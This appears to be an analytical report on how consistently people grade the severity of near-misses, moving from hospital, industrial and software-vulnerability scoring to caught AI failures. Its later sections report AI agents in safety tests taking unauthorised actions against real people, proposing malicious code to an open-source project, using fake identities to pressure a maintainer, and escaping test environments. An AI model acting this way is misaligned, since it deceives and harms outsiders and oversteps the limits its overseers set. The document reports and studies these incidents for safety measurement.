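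Hallowell reports that agreement within the team rose from 65% to 95%, but both figures are hard to interpret. The report also gives 65% as the average agreement among the 113 practitioners, which equals the average share who answered yes in the four cases. That share doesn't measure agreement, since it would be zero if everyone had answered no. The average share who sided with the majority was 72%.

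Hallowell gives a figure of about 60% for the team's own discussion of ten real cases. He explains that 50% would mean complete disagreement, which suggests that he was counting the share of members in the majority. If the 95% also measures that share, 19 of the 20 members typically chose the same category, and two members picked at random would have agreed about 90% of the time, which is high by the standards of hospital studies.

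The people who reached this level of agreement had written the rules themselves, revised them repeatedly in response to the cases they were classifying, and discussed the cases on which they differed. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared habits as well as clear rules. The same may be true of the Australian pharmacists who practised on the same records. Hallowell adds that the figure holds "when the definitions and instructions are carefully followed", which could exclude some of the mistakes that ordinary users make. A better test would give a large group of practitioners the same new cases, but give only half of them the finished rules.

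No independent test of this kind appears to have been published. *ASTM E2920-26 and the EEI Safety Classification Learning Model* (2026), a blog post by the safety software vendor Intelex, repeats the rise from 65% to 95% and says it happened when the model "was deployed", but the original report describes a result from the team that developed the model.

The model was designed more for agreement than for accuracy. *The Power to Prevent Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (2020), a set of slides from the Edison Electric Institute, the industry association behind the model, lists among its objectives: "There is no 'right answer' only what we can agree upon". Agreement is a sensible starting point for companies that want to pool their reports, but the events they agree on may not be the ones most like fatal accidents.

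In the construction study, a panel of safety experts judged, without knowing the outcomes, whether seven possible causes were present in serious accidents, PSIFs and minor injuries. The serious accidents and the PSIFs did not differ significantly. Minor injuries differed from both in two ways. Direct controls were more often in place, and so was a properly followed work plan. The result for controls is partly circular, because the researchers had defined a PSIF as an event without a direct control. The result for work plans is better evidence that PSIFs resemble fatal accidents, because work plans are not part of the definition.

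The electric companies use the same ideas to inspect work in progress. In a high-energy control assessment, an observer lists every high-energy hazard at a site and scores the share that have a direct control. No agreement figures for these assessments appear to have been published either. Edison Electric Institute's *HECA calibration key*, an answer sheet for training observers, shows how much judgement the assessments still require. In one photograph, four of the six hazards are controlled, for a score of 67%. The key notes "This one is tricky" beside one of the four, a suspended load, and accepts the rigging as adequate. An observer who rejected it would score the site at 50%. The key also lists the suspended load twice, once for its motion and once for the risk that it falls. An observer who listed it only once would divide by five instead of six.

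### Whether experience improves these judgements

Carvalho and Melo found that analysts with practical experience agreed with each other no more than those without, and that experts in matrix methods agreed no more than non-experts. Their groups were small, with 15 experts and 29 non-experts, so they could have missed a modest difference. But Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, give a reason to expect little benefit from experience. They reviewed research on expert judgement, mostly about the likelihood of major accidents, and argue that experience builds expertise only when people find out how accurate their judgements were. People who grade near-misses almost never get that feedback.

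Even good feedback may not help much. Rae and Alexander describe an experiment in which insurance underwriters, who regularly saw mortality data at work, estimated mortality risks only slightly better than lay people. The review finds that experts lose this advantage when they estimate something nobody yet knows, but often remain confident. The practitioners in the dropped-tool survey fit this description, rating their confidence at 4.6 out of 5 on average, although two of them would have disagreed on more than a third of the cases.

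Expert knowledge is more useful where the physical causes are well understood. An engineer can work out whether a lanyard would have held an 8-pound tool, and a trauma surgeon knows how badly a falling one can injure a shoulder, but neither is better than anyone else at judging whether a colleague would have been standing underneath. Experience may also have helped hospital managers grade actual harm, because hospital staff often see how patients fare. The more experienced managers agreed with each other more than their less experienced colleagues did.

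Splitting a judgement into parts, as the electric companies' model does, lets a firm assign each part to someone who knows about it. Rae and Alexander consider the evidence for this approach mixed. Errors in the parts may cancel out, but if the split itself is wrong, it will mislead every expert who uses it in the same direction. An energy threshold set too low would have that effect.

Rae and Alexander are more confident about averaging independent estimates, and explain why it works. Suppose a falling tool had a 10% chance of hitting someone, and two raters estimate 4% and 20%. They are wrong by 6 and 10 points, or 8 on average, but the mean of their estimates, 12%, is wrong by only 2. If they had both guessed too high, at 15% and 25%, the mean would be wrong by 10 points, the same as the raters' average error. Averaging therefore does no worse than picking one of the raters at random,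 and does better whenever their estimates fall on both sides of the truth. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more elaborate ways of combining expert opinions improve on a simple average.

They also describe an unresolved dispute about giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions, the method that software like the airline's usually uses. Critics object that a person can be good at stating how uncertain they are without knowing much about the subject. Defenders reply that the weights are meant to reward that skill, and that it should carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers were still arguing about this 25 years after the method appeared.

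## Which features of a grading scheme go with higher agreement

The Australian pharmacists reached a kappa of 1.0, while the practitioners who read about dropped tools reached just under 0.2. But the two groups differed in their training, their cases, the question they answered and the number of levels they could choose from, so we can't tell from the gap alone which of these differences mattered. The table lists the main studies, from potential harm to actual harm.

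| Cases | Graders | What they judged | Levels | Training | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 radiotherapy reports | Department staff | Harm and remaining barriers together | 5 | Some attended safety meetings | Alpha 0.376 | Mullen and colleagues |
| 33 radiotherapy cases | 3 students | Size of the dose error | 5 | None described | Kappa 0.139 | *Inter-Rater Variability in Classification of Incidents in a New Incident Reporting System* |
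| 50 medication errors | 30 health professionals | Potential outcome | 0 to 10 | None described | 0.50 to 0.57 for one judge | Dean and Barber |
| 138 intercepted chemotherapy prescriptions | Pairs of specialists | Harm if nobody had responded | 7 | None described | Kappa 0.42 to 0.75 | Ranchon and colleagues |
| Errors in children's drug orders | 3 pharmacists | Potential severity, under detailed guidelines | 5 | Practice on shared records | Kappa 0.76, later 1.0 | Westbrook and colleagues |
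| 108 medication incidents | 3 pharmacists | Potential harm | 5 | None described | Kappa 0.29 | Stephens and colleagues |
| Suspected drug events in children | 3 health professionals | Whether the event could have caused harm | 2 | Trained reviewers | Kappa 0.20 | Kunac and colleagues |
| 6 factory hazards | 44 analysts | Severity of a possible accident | 3 or more | Mixed experience | Alpha about 0.25 to 0.5 | Carvalho and Melo |
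| 4 dropped-tool cases | 113 practitioners | Whether the event could have killed or gravely injured | 2 | None described | Kappa just under 0.2 | Hallowell |
| 174 near-misses and harmful events | 4 surgeons | Category under three schemes | Varies | None described | Kappa 0.33 to 0.47 | Stone and colleagues |
| 400 safety events | 9 clinicians | Actual harm | 5 | One session | Kappa 0.51 | Anatchkova and colleagues |
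| 9 scenarios | Hospital managers | Actual harm | 5 | None described | Kappa 0.47 | *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* |
| 9 scenarios | 287 nurses | Mostly actual harm | 7 | None for the survey | Kappa 0.21 | Lee and colleagues |
| 120 complications in newborns | 2 observers at each of 4 hospitals | Actual harm | 5 | 30 minutes | ICC 0.69 | *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* |
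| Drug harm in 25 older patients | 2 expert teams | Actual harm | 2, merged from 5 | Trained in the method | Kappa 0.85 | *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* |

Most contrasts in the table are between studies, so a feature may go with higher agreement because the cases were easier or the statistic was different. The choice of statistic alone can make a large difference. The doctors in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* agreed on 92.9% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12. The version of kappa used in the radiotherapy students' study, which treats every answer as equally likely by chance, would give 0.86 for the same level of agreement.

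### Two versions of a scheme in one study

Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy, but few exist, and the most detailed one concerns actual harm. The neonatal severity scale has specific criteria for 35 common complications and a general table for everything else. A pause in breathing, for example, is mild if it ends by itself, moderate if it stops when a nurse stimulates the baby, and life-threatening if it calls for urgent intubation. In the general table, severity depends on whether the complication required "minor" or "major" changes in care, and observers have to decide what counts as major.

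Two observers at each of four hospitals, in Belgium, Japan, Canada and the United States, independently graded 30 complications using a general table from cancer trials. They then took a 30-minute training module and graded another 30 complications with the new scale.

| Complications | Same grade, before | Same grade, after | ICC before | ICC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 63% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
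| With specific criteria in the new scale | 59% | 66% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| With general criteria only | 49% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Exact agreement rose by about 7 percentage points both for complications with specific criteria and for those with only general criteria, so the specific criteria don't explain the rise. Training, practice or luck would explain it equally well. The two kinds differed in how far apart the observers' grades were when they disagreed. With only general criteria, more pairs of grades were two levels apart, which lowered the ICC even though exact matches had become more common. These complications were probably not just harder to grade, because they had the slightly higher ICC before the new scale was introduced.

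The evidence is limited because each phase used different babies, and only 34 complications in the second phase relied on the general criteria. The published confidence interval for the overall improvement just excludes no change, but it is surprisingly narrow for 120 cases per phase. By a standard approximation, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 0.66 and 0.69 about two-thirds of the time. The rise from 0.65 to 0.80 is more convincing, since chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 4% of the time.

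A hospital could not simply use such criteria for near-misses, because they describe what happened to the baby and what treatment followed, and a near-miss has no such outcome or treatment to look up. Specific criteria for intercepted errors would have to use features of the error, such as the drug, the route and the multiple of the intended dose. Writing them would also take a lot of work. The scale for cancer trials, for example, has specific criteria for 837 kinds of event.

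The study of older patients compares different questions instead of different scales. Two teams, each with a physician and a pharmacist, reviewed the same records. Their kappa was 0.85 for severity, 0.38 for whether the harm was preventable and 0.19 for how certain it was that a drug had caused it. The researchers attribute the higher agreement on severity to the scale, which has explicit criteria for each type of event. However, they had merged its five levels into two, and they could compare severity ratings only for harm that both teams had found, which was probably the most obvious. The teams also used a list of warning signs, such as abnormal laboratory results. They agreed on 9 of the 11 harmful events linked to the list and on 20 of the other 33. This is consistent with specific prompts improving agreement, but the numbers are small.

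The surgeons in Stone and colleagues' study classified the same 174 cases under all three schemes, so neither the raters nor the case mix can explain the differences in agreement. The confidence interval for the NCC MERP index (0.30 to 0.35) is entirely below those for the new scheme (0.39 to 0.44) and for Clavien-Dindo (0.43 to 0.50). Clavien-Dindo may have had the highest agreement because it grades complications by treatment, which is recorded. But a near-miss involves no treatment. If the surgeons put every near-miss in the lowest category, their agreement would have risen without any of them judging what could have happened.

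Rewording the levels had less effect on agreement. Managers using version 1.2 of the AHRQ Harm Scale agreed more on some scenarios and less on others than the different group of managers who had tested version 1.1. In the Bath test, the number of judges needed stayed at three when percentages replaced a score.

### Ranking the features

A feature of a grading scheme can raise agreement by helping raters answer the same question more consistently, by changing the question, or by giving them fewer grades to choose from. The features below are ranked by how well the evidence supports the first of these effects.

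| Feature | Evidence | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging independent grades | Strong | Cancels part of each rater's error |
| Practice on shared cases with feedback | Moderate | Brings raters to one standard, right or wrong |
| Specific criteria | Moderate for actual harm, untested for near-misses | Leaves less to interpret |
| Complete reports | Weak | Leave fewer gaps for raters to fill |
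| Raters from one profession | Mixed | Excludes differences between professions |
| Anchors tied to measurable quantities | Mixed | Often replace the question with an easier one |
| Fewer levels | Weak, though kappa often rises | Removes distinctions |
| A fixed rule about safeguards | Untested | Settles what raters imagine |
| Independent grading before discussion | None that it raises agreement | Makes disagreement visible |

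Averaging raters' scores has the strongest support because it improves reliability whenever their errors are at least partly independent, and because the medication studies found similar gains in several countries. Walsh and colleagues found that a second reviewer greatly improved reliability for actual harm. Their figures imply a reliability of 0.62 for one physician and 0.77 for two, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Averaging does not remove any bias that all the raters share.

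For a yes-or-no decision, a hospital can count how many raters say yes. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians rate 319 case reports to work out how many reviewers must call an outcome an adverse event before the probability that it was one exceeds 50%, 75% or 95%. As an invented example, suppose one report in ten deserves a high grade, and each rater independently recognises 80% of those and wrongly grades 5% of the rest as high. A report that one rater grades high then has a 64% chance of deserving it, and a report that two raters grade high has a 97% chance. But a hospital that investigated a report only when both raters graded it high would miss 36% of the deserving reports, compared with 20% if it relied on one rater.

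The best evidence for practice with feedback still comes from the study of Australian pharmacists. It had no comparison group, so the pharmacists' practice, their discussions or the test they had to pass could each explain the result. In the study of older patients, the second team had been trained in the method without such practice, and its kappa with the first team was only 0.24 for whether a drug had harmed the patient.

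Complete reports probably help, but the evidence is mixed. The radiotherapy students disagreed less over the longer narratives. In an earlier test of the neonatal scale, 12 observers using trial report forms reached an ICC of 0.63, slightly below the 0.69 reached by observers who could examine the baby and read the full record. The neonatal researchers warn that a short summary can also raise agreement, because every rater then sees the same few facts. With a full record, two raters can notice different facts or weigh them differently. The researchers suggest a structured form with all the facts the criteria require, which seems a sensible way to make reports complete without that drawback.

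Reviewers from a single profession can miss events that another profession would catch, and agreement figures don't show this. In the study of older patients, a physician and a pharmacist reviewed records separately before they met. Of the 118 harmful events they settled on, only the physician had spotted 27% and only the pharmacist had spotted 24%. Two physicians might have agreed more but found fewer events. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* nevertheless recommends reviewers with similar training from the same institution if they are to grade on a scale. That recommendation is based on experience rather than a test. Sharing a profession doesn't guarantee agreement either, since the two practising pharmacists in Stephens and colleagues' trial had a kappa of only 0.20.

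Having raters grade independently before discussion only measures their agreement. Earlier research cited in the study of older patients found that discussion raises agreement within a pair of reviewers but not between pairs. A hospital with two panels could therefore get different grades for the same near-miss, even if the members of each panel agree with each other.

### Changing the question or narrowing the grades

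A fixed rule about safeguards has the strongest argument for it, because without one the pharmacist and the ward manager are answering different questions. It also has the least evidence. *Implementation of Incident Learning in the Safety and Quality Management of Radiotherapy* describes a department that uses the AAPM's rule, and Basil and colleagues fixed four assumptions, but the effect on agreement is unknown in both cases.

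The gain in agreement may be limited, since the airline investigators disagreed even when the questions named the outcome to grade. A rule like the AAPM's also doesn't lower the grade when an error is caught early.

Measurable anchors work well when the quantity is in the report, as the energy of a dropped tool can be. The radiotherapy students agreed least on the dose error, even though it was graded in percentages. According to slides from the AAPM, the toxicity and dose scales were both blank in most early RO-ILS entries. When staff can't calculate the quantity from the report, they have to guess the number, just as they would guess a verbal grade. Even a well-measured quantity may reflect something other than potential severity, as the distance between two aircraft does.

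The easiest way to improve a kappa is to use fewer levels. Merging levels raised it for both Stephens and colleagues' pharmacists and the Korean nurses, although their ratings hadn't changed. For the two neurologists who graded multiple sclerosis, merging four levels into two raises the unweighted kappa from 0.21 to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on where the levels are split. Much of the gain comes from no longer counting small disagreements, which a weighted kappa would also discount without merging the levels.

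Raters who are asked a yes-or-no question from the start can still disagree about where the line is. The dropped-tool practitioners and Kunac and colleagues' reviewers had only two answers to choose from, and their kappas were about 0.2. The framework for patient-reported outcomes nevertheless favours an "all-or-none" judgement, on the grounds that it leaves little room for disagreement. Two levels are enough if the hospital has only one decision to make, such as whether to investigate, but the line between them needs as clear a definition as any level on a longer scale.

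Hospitals can also make scores more consistent by grading types of error instead of individual errors. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* describes a Brazilian team that found 203 errors and grouped similar ones to get a list of 67. Judges scored the 67, and the team gave each of the other 136 the score of the error it resembled. This saves time and removes one source of inconsistency, because similar errors always get the same score. But a missed dose in a stable patient then gets the same score as the same missed dose in a fragile one, even if the severity differs.

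### What disagreement does to a near-miss index

Disagreement over grades can also distort severity totals. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes a severity-weighted index to help hospital leaders set priorities. Staff grade each near-miss by the worst reasonable outcome if nobody had intercepted it. A minor grade counts 1, moderate 2, major 3 and catastrophic 5, and the index is the sum over a reporting period. In an invented example, a hospital with ten near-misses in a quarter has an index of 19.

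Suppose the next quarter brings ten equally dangerous near-misses, but a nurse has taken over the grading from a doctor. In Bourne and colleagues' study of prescribing errors, nurses graded about half a level higher than doctors on average. If the new grader puts five of the ten near-misses one level higher, the result could look like this:

| Grade | Weight | Doctor's count | Nurse's count |
|---|---|---|---|
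| Minor | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Moderate | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Major | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Index** | | **19** | **25** |

The index has risen by 32%, although nothing has changed on the wards. The grade given to a single report can also change the index. If the catastrophic near-miss in the first quarter was the insulin order, the index is 19 with the pharmacist's grade and 16 with the ward manager's.

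A grader who is merely inconsistent can give the same set of near-misses different totals on different occasions. Suppose a grader has a 20% chance of scoring any near-miss one level too high and a 20% chance of scoring it one level too low, where the scale allows it. If that grader scored the same ten near-misses twice, the two totals would differ by at least 4 points about one time in five.

As'ad considers the index most informative when a hospital reports at least several dozen near-misses a quarter. Larger numbers reduce the effect of random inconsistency but not that of a change of grader. With 100 near-misses in the same proportions, the standard deviation from random errors falls from about 10% of the index to about 3%, but a change of grader would still raise the index by 32%.

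As'ad did not test inter-rater reliability but recommends training, calibration exercises and periodic checks of agreement. For the index, those checks should include the average difference between graders as well as kappa, because kappa can rise when one grader is consistently harsher. A hospital that changes graders could also have the new one regrade the previous quarter's reports without seeing the old grades. If those ten near-misses now add up to 25 instead of 19, the increase came from the change of grader.

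## Grading caught AI failures when raters disagree

A hospital's near-miss index can jump when a new person takes over the grading, and organisations that grade AI failures face the same problem. A caught AI failure is harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system that a person, a safeguard or luck stopped before it caused serious harm. No published study appears to have measured how closely independent raters agree on how bad such failures could have been, though AI developers may have tested their own severity tiers privately. The nearest evidence comes from people who graded actual harm in AI incidents, imagined harm from AI products, or the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out tasks through actions such as running commands or editing files.

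### Agreement about harm from AI systems

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use language models to grade reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. Their *AI Incident Tracker* rates ten types of harm, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The researchers had two people with backgrounds in AI research grade 10 incidents separately, using the same instructions as the models. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.31 for the two reviewers' 100 pairs of severity grades. The reviewers reached 0.56 when they sorted the incidents into the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act.

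These severity grades measure actual harm. MIT grades an incident as negligible for any type of harm that wasn't reported, so a failure that someone caught in time could score 1 on all ten scales. This rule may also have lowered the kappa, since an incident rarely causes most of the ten types of harm and nearly all the grades may have been 1. The kappa is imprecise because it is based on only ten incidents.

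*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of MIT's data with 1,498 incidents and separate grades for direct, indirect and inferred severity. The inferred grades may come closer to potential harm, but the two reviewers gave only one grade per type of harm, so their kappa doesn't show whether people agree less about inferred harm. An older scheme for the same database, described in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur in future.

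The closest figure for rater agreement on potential harm in real AI incidents comes from Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), who collected 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They gave an incident a "plausible worst-case" flag when they could not confirm from the report that harm had fully happened. Two researchers separately coded a random sample of 150 incidents, with a kappa of 0.58 for the flag and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the category of harm. The flag records only whether the harm might still be unrealised, not how bad it could have been. Kunac and colleagues' reviewers also disagreed at this earlier stage, when deciding whether an event could have harmed a child at all.

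Agreement was far lower when raters graded the severity of purely imaginary harms. *Farsight* (2024) evaluated a tool of the same name that prompts people building AI applications to think about what could go wrong. Seven raters assessed 895 possible harms, with three raters per harm. They rated how strongly they agreed that "this harm is severe" and that "this harm is likely to happen". The mean weighted kappa was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood. These ratings are a poor model for grading caught failures, because a caught failure gives raters a real event to start from. The raters also had no anchors to define "severe".

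People agree on whether an AI agent did something wrong. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), annotators judged whether single actions by agents that operate a computer fitted the user's task. Their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The remaining disagreements were mainly about the severity of harm. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders tagged five AI security incidents and also differed most over harm. Radiotherapy staff, too, agreed far better on the type of event than on its danger.

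Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied real sessions in which a software developer had objected to something a coding agent did. Two researchers labelled 100 of these episodes. They agreed on whether the problem had been resolved in 92% of them and on how severe the damage was in 71%, even though they were rating actual damage and could read what followed in the record. Language models also agreed with each other less about severity (68%) than about most other questions, and Tang and colleagues suggest that severity is inherently difficult to judge. But vague boundaries between the severity levels would also reduce agreement among both people and models, and clearer definitions could fix that.

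In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), people read only the opening part of an agent's run and rated how unethical it was from 0 to 5. This resembles a caught failure, because the rater sees an action that stopped partway. For runs set in academic work, agreement between two people (alpha) was 0.54 after the researchers reduced the ratings to two levels. But the ratings measure ethics rather than severity of harm. An agent that lies about a trivial matter may behave worse than one that deletes a database by mistake, even though the deletion could do more harm.

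*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) would be a good source of cases for a direct test of how consistently raters judge AI near-misses. It contains 487 records of agent failures and attacks, some of them near-misses, and notes separately whether anyone suffered a real consequence. It reports no figures on agreement between raters.

### Severity scores for software flaws

Software security teams have graded potential harm for much longer. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and companies try to grade and repair it before an attacker does. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an analyst answers eight questions about the flaw, such as how an attacker would reach it and what data they could read. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity level from none to critical.

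Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 regular users of CVSS, a system for rating the severity of software flaws, each score four flaws from a set of eight. Their analysis concentrated on three questions that experts had called difficult, so users probably agree more on the rest. One of the three asks whether a flaw in one component can affect others outside it. For each of the five flaws examined on this question, about 60% of users gave one answer and 40% the other. At that split, two users picked at random would agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing.

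Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of their four flaws again. They gave the same severity rating in 67 of 118 cases (57%), and 68% of them changed at least one of their two ratings. If every user had a 57% chance of repeating each rating, we would expect 68% (1 − 0.57²) to change at least one. The inconsistency was therefore spread across the group, so removing a few careless users would not have helped much.

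Years of experience with the system made no difference to how often users gave the officially correct answers. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of users had never read them. The guidance was also spread across three documents. A similar rulebook for AI failures would need to show raters its hard cases as they grade.

Even when a judgement is split into eight questions, a rater can decide on a grade first and then choose answers that produce it. One user admitted to picking an implausible answer because it forced the score down to "low", which seemed about right for that flaw. As with the runway calculator, the result is only as consistent as the answers raters give.

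### A maintainer who refused malicious code

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models before and after release. In late July 2026 it set agents a cyber security challenge, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It then used fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

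AISI found no resulting harm. It assessed each unauthorised action for its potential to cause harm, and wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". To grade this one, a rater has to imagine that the maintainer said yes and decide what happened next. An invented four-level scale is enough to show how much depends on that decision:

- minor: people have to clean up, but the code runs on nobody's computer
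- moderate: the code runs on a small number of computers, and their owners can restore them
- major: the code runs on thousands of computers, or some owners suffer lasting losses
- catastrophic: essential services fail or people die

| What the rater assumes after the maintainer accepts | Grade |
|---|---|
| AISI notices within days, and the project removes the code before releasing a new version | Minor |
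| Nobody notices for three months, and a few dozen people install the new version | Moderate |
| Nobody notices for three months, and thousands of other programs include the project | Major, or catastrophic if hospitals or power stations use those programs |

The assumption about discovery matters most, because the number of users affects the grade only if the code stays in place long enough to reach them. If AISI notices before then, the grade is minor. The number of users is also easier to settle, because somebody can look up how widely other programs use the project and add that to the report.

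Some evidence suggests that discovery would have come early. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, soon found the proposed code, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, so AISI would probably have learned of the code within about three days if it had been accepted. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself, so an agent that attracted less attention might have gone unnoticed.

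Raters must also decide whether to judge the potential harm of this test or of a similar event elsewhere. Outside AISI, there might be no security team watching the agent, but the public versions of the models have safeguards that AISI had removed. With the insulin order, the ward manager likewise had to decide whether to consider the patient in the report or a typical patient on the ward.

Some raters would give a high grade for the deception itself, whatever happened to the code. In its technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. How much the model understood would not change what the code could have done to anyone's computer, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the model might do next. A scheme that combines the deception and the potential harm in one grade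 will have the same problem as the near-miss risk index, which mixes harm with remaining barriers. It would be better to ask raters about each separately.

The word "serious" can describe the intended response to an incident as well as the harm it caused. AISI called the episode "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, although it knew of no harm. AISI was describing how it intended to respond. The Korean nurses who called a mislabelled specimen a "sentinel event" may have been using that category in the same way.

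### Escalation and reporting thresholds

Suppose that one rater of caught AI failures had a reliability of 0.376, the alpha for the radiotherapy near-misses. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of three raters' grades would have a reliability of about 0.64, and it would take seven raters to reach 0.8. Treating alpha as a single rater's reliability is an approximation, and AI failures may be easier or harder to grade than radiotherapy near-misses.

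Applied to the studies of AI harm, the same approximation gives very different numbers of raters:

| What people judged | Kind of harm | Agreement | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of possible harms from AI applications (*Farsight*) | Potential | 0.09 | 41 |
| Severity of harm in AI incidents (MIT) | Actual | 0.31 | 9 |
| Whether an agent's unfinished run was unethical (*PreAct-Bench*) | Neither | 0.54 | 4 |
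| Whether harm was only a plausible worst case (Jiao and colleagues) | Potential | 0.58 | 3 |

The two severity questions need the most raters, but the cases and coefficients differ too much to rank the schemes.

A developer that escalates the most severe tenth of its failures to senior staff might ask how many of the same failures another panel would have chosen. If the scores follow a bell curve, the answers are as follows:

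| Raters on each panel | Reliability of the mean | Share of one panel's choices that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.81 | 57% |

Even with seven raters each, enough to satisfy most researchers who study medication errors, the panels would disagree on more than four in ten of the escalated failures. This can happen at a reliability of 0.8 because that figure describes the whole range of scores, while agreement at a strict cut-off depends only on the cases near it.

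When two raters each give a yes-or-no grade, the rule for combining their answers matters as much as the raters do. In the example of 100 near-miss reports, 16 are escalated if one high grade is enough, and 4 if both raters must grade the report high. Assume that one failure in ten deserves a high grade, and that each rater recognises 80% of those failures and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Escalating when either rater gives a high grade then catches 96% of the failures that deserve one, but just under half of the escalated reports are false alarms. That seems acceptable for AI failures, because an unnecessary review takes a few hours and missing a warning could be much worse.

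Disagreement between raters matters more when the law requires reporting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the existing duties as narrow. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but its definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of developers and cover catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control.

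A duty to report that depends on actual harm will miss most caught failures. Basing it on potential severity would include them, but two companies with the same failure could disagree in good faith about whether to report it. Regulators could avoid much of this disagreement by basing the duty on what the system did, such as whether it acted against outsiders without permission. The annotators in *When Actions Go Off-Task* agreed well on that sort of question. Such a rule would bring in more trivial events, which the regulator would have to sort.

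### Trends and comparisons between laboratories

Imperfect grading can hide a real change in how often serious failures happen. Suppose a developer catches 1,000 failures in a year, of which 10 deserve a high-severity grade, and its graders recognise 80% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They will report about 58 high-severity failures, about 50 of them false alarms. If the number that deserve the grade doubles to 20 the next year, the graders will report about 65. The reported number will have risen by only 13%, which a manager could easily put down to chance.

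Inconsistent grading can also make severity appear to change when it hasn't. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* shows the severity of toxic and malicious content rising over seven years, with fewer incidents graded negligible each year. Severity may really have risen, but fuller news reports could also have led the grading model to give higher grades. Changing the model partway through could also create a false trend, as could a change of grader at a hospital. MIT plans to regrade the whole database with its new model and instructions, which should prevent a false trend from the change of model.

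The choice of what to count as one event can affect a trend more than the grades do. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The number of matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the later entries describe many conversations. Three of the 12 entries were reports of safety tests. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that raw counts rise when more people use AI or the press gives it more attention, even if each use is no more dangerous.

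AISI's case poses the same problem. It involved 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, but AISI says the actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one agent's sustained effort. A database could reasonably record 1, 10 or 19 events.

The choice between counting actions and counting runs also affects comparisons between developers. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Counted by run, the actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The difference is still large, but the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one agent's behaviour could have raised the count for several others.

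Comparisons are even harder when each company grades its own failures. Suppose two companies each catch 200 failures, 20 of which deserve a high severity grade. Graders at the first company recognise 80% of those 20 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, so they report 25 severe failures. Graders at the second recognise 60% and wrongly flag 1%, so they report about 14. The first company looks nearly twice as dangerous, although its systems are no worse and its graders found more of the severe failures. If the companies exchanged a sample of reports and graded them without seeing each other's grades, they could measure how differently their graders judge severity.

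Some comparisons of severity may not be worth making. AISI's disclosure was the third in three weeks about agents that had affected real systems during tests, according to The Record, a news site. OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test environment, and Anthropic's had compromised three organisations after staff left internet access open by mistake. Many people described the three incidents as increasingly severe, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests treating them as different kinds of failure that need different remedies. That approach is more useful to a company deciding what to fix than an argument over which incident was worst.

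### Raters who work for the developer

A developer's own staff know how its systems work and can read logs that outsiders never see. They may also have reasons to grade leniently, since a high grade could delay a product or lead to a report to a regulator. Agreement among them does not rule out leniency, because they may all share these reasons.

Suppose two employees grade 100 failures and both rate the same 10 as high severity, giving them a kappa of 1. A panel of outsiders rates those 10 and another 10 as high. The two groups agree on 90% of the failures, with a kappa of 0.62, which Landis and Koch would call substantial. Yet the employees gave lower grades to half of the failures that the outsiders considered severe. A company that wants its grades to be believed should therefore publish its agreement with outsiders, including how many high grades each side gave.

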